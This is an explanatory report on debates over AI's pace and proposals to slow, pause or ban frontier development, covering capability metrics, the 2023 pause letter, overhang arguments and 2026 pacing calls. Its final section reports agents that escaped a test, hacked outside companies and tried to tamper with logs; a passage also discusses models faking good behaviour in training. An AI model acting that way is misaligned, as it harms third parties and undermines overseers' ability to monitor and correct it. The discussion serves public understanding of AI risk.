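# Whether AI is advancing too fast, and what agreement about the risk would justify a global ban

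## What it means to say that AI is moving too fast

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and the newest do longer and harder tasks than earlier ones. Many researchers, several heads of AI companies and most Americans polled in 2026 say that AI is advancing too fast, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would limit the pace of development, some would pause it, and some want a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

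### Too fast for what?

"Too fast" is a comparison, and people who use the phrase often leave out what they are comparing AI with.

One possible meaning is that AI capabilities are growing faster than progress in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If so, each new model can do more damage while its makers understand it no better. This is hard to check because there is no accepted measure of alignment progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, but that figure measures effort, which could rise every year without the problem getting any easier.

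Others mean that AI is advancing faster than laws and institutions are adapting. Independent auditing is one example. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes audit requirements developing slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and wrangling in Congress, while outside evaluators still get access to the companies only with their permission. Either faster lawmaking or slower AI development would close this gap.

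Arguments for a ban rest mainly on comparing AI's pace with the time available to correct a mistake. Societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, but they could not do so after an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass such a point of no return during 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones treats his view as an outlier and reports that even people who fear these outcomes mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

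Someone who thinks every AI mistake will be repairable can agree that alignment and law are both lagging and still consider the present speed acceptable. Much of the dispute over pace is about whether every mistake will be repairable.

### How researchers measure the pace

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates a model by how long the tasks it can handle would take a human expert. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

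People often misread the number. It does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, since agents usually finish several times faster than the humans did. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do whatever a professional does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. It also reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

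METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), by November 2026 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal was relaying a report in The Information, and METR had changed its tasks in between, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the growth.

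The doubling time matters more than any single value, and estimates of it differ. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. Press accounts now usually give four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 for the latest update. These small differences compound. If a law takes two years to get from first draft to enforcement, horizons grow about elevenfold in that time with a seven-month doubling time and about a hundredfold with 3.6 months.

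METR's task set also shows how quickly AI can outgrow a test. METR published its first results in March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set and re-estimated 14 models on it. On 8 May 2026, fourteen months after the first results, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on only a few very long tasks, so one broken task or one bad guess at how long a human would take can shift the result by hours.

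METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from a new task suite. The suite has much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that the human completion times are now mostly estimates. Models did worse on the suite's tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

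*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis without treating the times humans took as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a little over one doubling, so at current rates it would move a forecast date by four or five months. The doubling time itself could be off if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

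The second common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Single benchmarks become outdated, so the index combines nearly 40 of them, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

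The two measures agree quite well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the stricter version of its measure. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 8 points a year means one every 7.5 months, close to METR's newer and older figures respectively. The agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers.

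How fast AI seems to be advancing can depend heavily on the measure used. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before its makers train it further for particular uses. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, although they are almost three years apart. The gains in those years came from the later training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Since GPT-5.3, perplexity has been improving again, and quickly.

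Public scores may also lag behind progress inside the companies. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The change looks larger at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main figure, which is that the company's own index has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because AI helped with the research. Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

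Naam objects to the charts themselves. He used data that OpenAI and Google released on real research tasks inside the two companies to find the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher.

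A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmarks, its performance on real work would trail by about a year and a half, which is little reassurance. Naam's stronger argument is that AI is improving more slowly on real tasks, so the gap keeps widening. His evidence for this is one company's figures over a few months. The same company, OpenAI, also reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. AI is therefore improving rapidly on real work too, though from a much lower base than the famous chart suggests, and nobody yet has a long enough record to say how rapidly.

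### Slowing, pausing, halting, prohibiting

People use "AI is moving too fast" loosely to mean different things. The differences are easiest to see by imagining a laboratory that sells one model, is testing a second, and plans to train a third more capable than either.

Under **slowing**, or pacing, a developer planning three models may build all of them. Capabilities keep rising, but at a rate limited so that safety work can keep up. The developer might have to wait some months between models, or show stronger safeguards before the third crosses a capability threshold, a measured level of ability beyond which nobody may train or use a model without those safeguards.

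A **pause** stops a defined activity for a limited time. If the activity is training models above a certain size, a laboratory can still sell its current model, test another it has already trained, and buy chips for the next one, which it can start training as soon as the pause ends.

A **halt** stops the same activity with no end date. Investors will notice that the third model can't go ahead until somebody makes a new decision, even if the daily work looks identical for the first few months.

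A **conditional prohibition** is a ban that stays in force until stated conditions are met. The laboratory may not train the third model, but it can work towards meeting the conditions that would make the training legal. The 2025 statement against superintelligence has this form, as does Christiano's recent proposal, which thezvi summarises as a call to pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Christiano calls it a "pause", but it would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date, so its length would depend on who decides that the condition holds.

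None of the four terms specifies what the laboratory has to stop doing. A six-month pause on all AI research would stop far more of its work this year than a permanent ban on superintelligence would.

### Large training runs and better algorithms

Most proposals restrict large training runs because such runs are hard to hide. They require thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and regulators can measure their compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

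Models also improve because researchers find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a regulator capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, then at that rate a run at the cap a year later would produce what 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have produced when the cap began. The factor would be 36 after two years and 216 after three. To hold capabilities still, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about a sixth of its previous level every year.

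That probably overstates the leak, since researchers also test new methods on big computers, and a tight cap would slow their discoveries. Even so, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and for that reason preferred a limit on perplexity to one on compute.

Restricting research on algorithms would address the problem at its source, but it is a much more intrusive rule. An algorithm is an idea that two people can discuss over lunch and test on modest hardware, so enforcement would mean limiting what scientists may study and publish. The rule would also restrict alignment researchers, who use many of the same methods.

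### The two numbers in "if the experts agree"

The rule "ban it if the experts agree that it is too dangerous" combines two thresholds. The risk threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which an activity counts as unacceptable. The agreement threshold is the share of relevant experts, or of the public, who must hold that view before the restriction begins or ends.

A hypothetical panel of 100 experts estimates the chance that a proposed AI system causes an existential catastrophe. Thirty say 0.5%, thirty say 3%, twenty-five say 10% and fifteen say 40%. The table applies different rules to these same estimates.

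| Risk threshold | Experts who put the risk above it | Ban if more than half must agree | Ban if nine-tenths must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 40 | No | No |
| 20% | 15 | No | No |

A politician could truthfully announce that most of these experts consider the system too dangerous, or that most do not, by setting the threshold at 1% or 5% without disclosing it. Averaging the estimates makes the problem worse, because the fifteen most worried members pull the panel's mean up to about 9.6%. A rule that bans anything with an average risk above 5% would therefore ban a system that sixty of the hundred experts consider safe enough by that standard.

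Whether a rule requires agreement to start a ban or to end one can matter more than the risk threshold or the share of experts who must agree. For example, a rule might treat any risk above 1% as too high and require 90 of 100 experts to agree. If 70 experts think the risk is too high and 30 think it is acceptable, there is not enough agreement to start a ban or to end an existing one. A laboratory could therefore build the system if there were no ban yet, but not if one were already in force.

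## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures by 29 March, including Elon Musk's and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak's. The total eventually reached 31,810.

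That total overstates how far the signatories agreed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. Some signatories later qualified their support, and somebody had maliciously added the names of people who never signed.

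### What the institute asked for, and why

The institute wanted every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the institute said governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and researchers could keep improving them.

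During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. Developers would also help policymakers set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark AI output and make companies liable for harm. The institute admitted in its FAQs that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would create the political will to start.

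The institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for "more powerful", but OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could say exactly where the threshold was.

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI that competes with humans at general tasks could do profound harm, up to the loss of control of civilisation.
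2. Nobody should develop powerful AI without well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the more confidence developers need.
3. Developers lack that confidence about systems beyond GPT-4, since they cannot understand, predict or reliably control the ones they have.
4. Competition makes it hard for one laboratory to stop alone, and unelected technology executives should not make this decision for everyone.
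5. Therefore all laboratories should stop together, and governments should make them stop if they won't.

The demand for confidence puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug regulators put it on the maker of a new medicine. It also supports a far longer stop than the six months the institute asked for, since laboratories that may proceed only when they are confident should wait until they are, even if that takes thirty years. But the institute proposed no test of confidence and nobody to apply it, so the pause could have ended without settling whether laboratories should proceed. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence replaced the time limit with conditions.

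The institute was also unclear about how safe AI systems would have to be. It wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which resembles the standard for a criminal conviction. But it cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, and these rule out only "unreasonable" safety risks. A system with a 2% chance of disaster would probably not meet the criminal standard, but a government could consider that risk reasonable if the benefits were large enough.

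### Could anyone slow AI down?

An obvious objection to a joint stop is that somebody will carry on. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, had addressed this three months earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote for people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. In her experience, they dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless or avoided the subject, although many were willing to attempt something as ambitious as designing a safe superintelligence.

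Grace pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, and they held back without needing an explicit agreement. These cases show that economic pressure can be resisted, but none of these technologies offered a quick military advantage, which governments fear losing in AI.

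She also thought people called AI an arms race without checking the payoffs. In her toy game, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. The table shows one player's expected payoff.

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival builds: build / don't build | If the rival doesn't build: build / don't build |
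|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 / −10 | +9 / 0 |
| 50% | −6 / −10 | −1 / 0 |
| 100% | −11 / −10 | −11 / 0 |

Building is always the better move when there is no risk of destruction, and never when destruction is certain. When the risk is 50%, the best move is to copy the rival, so two players who can see each other holding back have no reason to build. The same is true in this game for any risk between 45% and 90%.

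Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and ten units is far too small a loss to assign to extinction. If the loss is 1,000 units instead, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back at any risk above about 0.9%, rather than 45%. The 90% figure stays the same because the game assumes that a second builder adds no risk, so a player whose rival is building faces the same chance of extinction whether or not they build too. In this model, being able to verify that everyone has stopped matters more than how long they stop.

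Grace built a more detailed model in which unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. For the values she chose, a player whose rival is racing should still go as slowly as possible, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a better chance of finishing first.

She guessed that slowing AI was probably a good idea and argued that even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, since safety research would continue and politics and public opinion could change. Mainly, she wanted people to stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

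### The compute overhang objection

Even if everyone stopped, the pause might make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving, but laboratories would not be allowed to use the extra computing power to train larger models. Critics call this unused capacity a compute overhang, or hardware overhang, and fear that capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended.

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on each training run, which buys one unit of computing power today. At that rate, without a pause, the laboratory can use 1.3 units after one year, 1.7 after two, 2.3 after three, 3 after four and 4 after five. Safety researchers can study each model before the next one arrives.

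Suppose governments ban training runs above one unit for five years but don't restrict chipmakers, then lift the ban all at once. The same $100 million now buys four units. The laboratory ends up where it would have been without the ban, but it has skipped the models in between, so nobody has had the chance to find their faults.

Over the six-month pause that the institute requested, better hardware would add only about 15% to effective compute at Belrose's rate. Better algorithms would add more, multiplying effective compute by about 2.4 at Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. The two gains together would multiply it by about 2.8.

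A longer pause could produce a much larger jump, although some estimates are inflated. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that a three-year pause would allow training runs about 32,000 times larger, with factors of 64 each from hardware and algorithms and 8 from bigger budgets. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times better than the last. With Belrose's doubling time, the hardware factor would be 2.3 instead of 64.

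The post argues that a pause would slow the hardware too. Laboratories that can't train larger models order fewer chips, so chipmakers invest less, and fewer people enter the field. Commenters objected that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and that companies would still need many chips to run existing models. One guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if governments paused only the largest training runs, which was all the institute asked for. Restricting research and chipmaking as well would leave a smaller overhang, but fewer governments would agree to it.

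Laboratories also might not catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) contrasts two simple models. In one, laboratories jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at their old speed from where they stopped, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, since a laboratory learns from each training run how to manage a larger one. A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, which regulators could avoid by raising the limit in steps. Belrose doubted that real governments would lift a pause so carefully.

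History offers little support for a jump. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars, and the record rose sharply for two years but didn't quite return to its earlier trend. This makes a jump less likely, but AI may be unusual. As a commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out, many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper.

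AI Impacts says one reason for the lack of examples is that governments seldom lift bans completely, because the coalition that won the ban is usually still around when it is due to expire. This is awkward for supporters of a short pause, since the pause would then avoid a jump only by becoming indefinite.

### Belrose's other objections

Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, also expected a pause to damage alignment research. She argued that researchers make progress by testing methods on models and fixing what goes wrong, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered well aligned already. She cited the years before 2020, when the field had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that she thought had mostly been useless or misleading.

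That comparison works badly for a six-month pause. Researchers had nothing like GPT-4 before 2020, whereas in March 2023 most had only just got access to it and had plenty left to learn. Her point is much stronger for a ten-year pause.

Belrose was also optimistic about alignment in general. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. She thought this would almost surely make a secret plan to kill people less likely, because such a plan does nothing to improve performance.

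Some readers of Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* replied that a model might behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. Such a model could earn the same ratings as one that shared its developers' aims, they argued, and developers who can read all the numbers inside it cannot necessarily interpret them. Belrose answered that neural networks favour simple solutions, which she found reassuring, and that people should argue about behaviour they can test. Her critics worried that testing for the most dangerous kinds of deception might itself be disastrous.

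Belrose also doubted that a pause would cover the whole world, and she opposed one even if it did. If only the United States and some allies paused, she expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, illegal projects to rent foreign chips, and rivals to catch up enough to force a hurried end to the pause. If every country joined, she feared that the global authority enforcing the pause could become a permanent tyranny.

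The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may well be true, but the institute also admitted that six months was too short for the safety work. Extending the pause to finish that work would have given other countries time to catch up.

The institute had placed the burden of proof on developers, but Belrose placed it on supporters of a pause, since governments leave most new technologies alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of her essay replied that most technologies carry basically no risk of catastrophe. Whichever side has the burden of proof is likely to lose the argument, because there is so little evidence about future systems.

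### What the laboratories did

No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If that was true, OpenAI held off training its next flagship model for about as long as the institute wanted, but for its own reasons and without verification. Google trained its Gemini models that year and released the first of them in December. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

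*Debate series* (2023), which announced the online debate that Belrose wrote for, said the letter was unlikely to pause AI development but had drawn substantial attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk.

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat possible extinction from AI as a "global priority", as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter.

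The letter would have required AI companies to stop work on their next models, while the statement warned of a danger without specifying a remedy. An executive could sign the statement while believing that the safest course was for his own careful company to build the technology first, and so could someone who wanted a permanent ban. The statement also gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

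The statement is therefore good evidence that the heads of the leading companies were willing to publicly call extinction a serious risk, but it does not show that they would have accepted any particular limit on their work. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, which is consistent with the sentence he signed.

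## The 2026 argument that capabilities are outrunning safety work

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him over the previous few months.

One was the speed of AI progress, which he thought had increased drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn. He feared this process would move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

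The other was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test and attacked other companies' computers. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

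He wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it keeps its safety promises. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may rise, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

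### What would you do with the time?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal failed because nobody had a good answer to this question. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

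An Anthropic co-founder believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would have companies use that time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and spend longer testing.

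Nora Belrose had opposed the 2023 pause on similar grounds, since it would have left alignment researchers without good models to test. Amodei thinks today's models are good enough. But next year's will be better, so the same reasoning could justify putting off the slowdown again. He thinks 2026 is the right moment because models are getting close to the point where a mistake would be catastrophic. Someone who doubts that has little reason to prefer a slowdown in 2026 to one in 2028.

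Amodei is also a bit unfair to the 2023 letter. Its supporters wanted to use some of the pause to set up auditors and regulators, which did not require better models, and he now says that time for public deliberation is one benefit of slowing down.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. For research done by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Still, Anthropic could double the 6% without waiting for its rivals to agree to anything. The company expects such numbers to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing, according to its *Measurements for understanding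 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If they didn't, a slowdown would improve safety much less.

People who are more worried than Amodei think a year or two is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation can make the risks acceptable at all. Neither side has a test for how much time is enough.

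### The employees' letter

People inside the AI companies had asked for a way to slow development before Amodei asked them to slow down. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism that could slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. On 28 July, over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

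An employee could sign the letter without thinking that AI was already moving too fast. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter on that understanding. The company expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to its statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). The letter is therefore good evidence that many people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they thought the time had come, which is what Amodei claimed six weeks later.

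### How much AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's claim about speed is fairly easy to test, although nearly all the data come from the companies.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached AL5.

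Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. It admits that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, as Business Today notes. The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI took over a quarter of the work and did it as fast as people had, the index would rise to 25% and research would go no faster.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take a staff member days. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure for October, when its agents succeeded on only 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Perhaps the days-long tasks are unusually well defined, or people help when the agents get stuck.

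Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration are all below two times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its later report on Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher, at 1.9 times, because METR also counted models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

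According to Infobae, METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes roughly 80% of it to AI. Its central figures imply that AI assistance alone makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. METR also warns that its baseline, the period before October 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Ramez Naam raised a similar objection to the public charts.

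Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Both numbers could be roughly right, because the work that AI can't speed up limits how fast the whole company can go. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

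"Drastically faster" is therefore a fair description if it means about twice as fast, with a wide margin of error, at the one company that outsiders have examined closely. The evidence for Amodei's date is weaker, because METR measures the change from October 2025, well before the summer he names. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI's contribution has grown over time.

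Even a doubling would not prove that safety is falling behind, since AI can speed up safety research too. If both went twice as fast, the gap might stay the same, though laws and institutions would have less time to respond. Amodei's argument holds only if safety work gains less from AI than capabilities do. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible because AI agents are best at problems where they can quickly check whether they have succeeded, and it is hard to check whether a model is hiding something.

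### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

About two weeks after Amodei's essay, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined the more extreme possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

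The process would start when AI can do research as well as human experts. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The real number could be ten times higher or lower, and they assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models.

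Millions of extra researchers would not produce progress in proportion, because the easy discoveries run out. To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software provides more labour, so they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

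Historical data from three areas of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The 17 months would begin only once AI did all of the research, and in August none of Anthropic's measured research had reached that level. The estimate of r is also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow instead of accelerating. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains that seem to come from better ideas may have come from bigger computers.

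Physical limits could matter more than r. If experiments need increasing compute as frontier models grow, better software alone could not produce an explosion, but Chan and colleagues say there is too little data to know. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling in their calculation. Toby Ord highlights this delay, the time needed to complete the loop once, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

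Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 analysis by Tom Cunningham and others. AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

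Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, and to prepare ways of restraining that research, such as a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They do not call for an immediate slowdown. They leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so a government could have the powers they recommend without knowing when to use them.

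### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei cites the July incident as evidence that alignment is already failing. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 internal agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, and were trying to score higher on the test.

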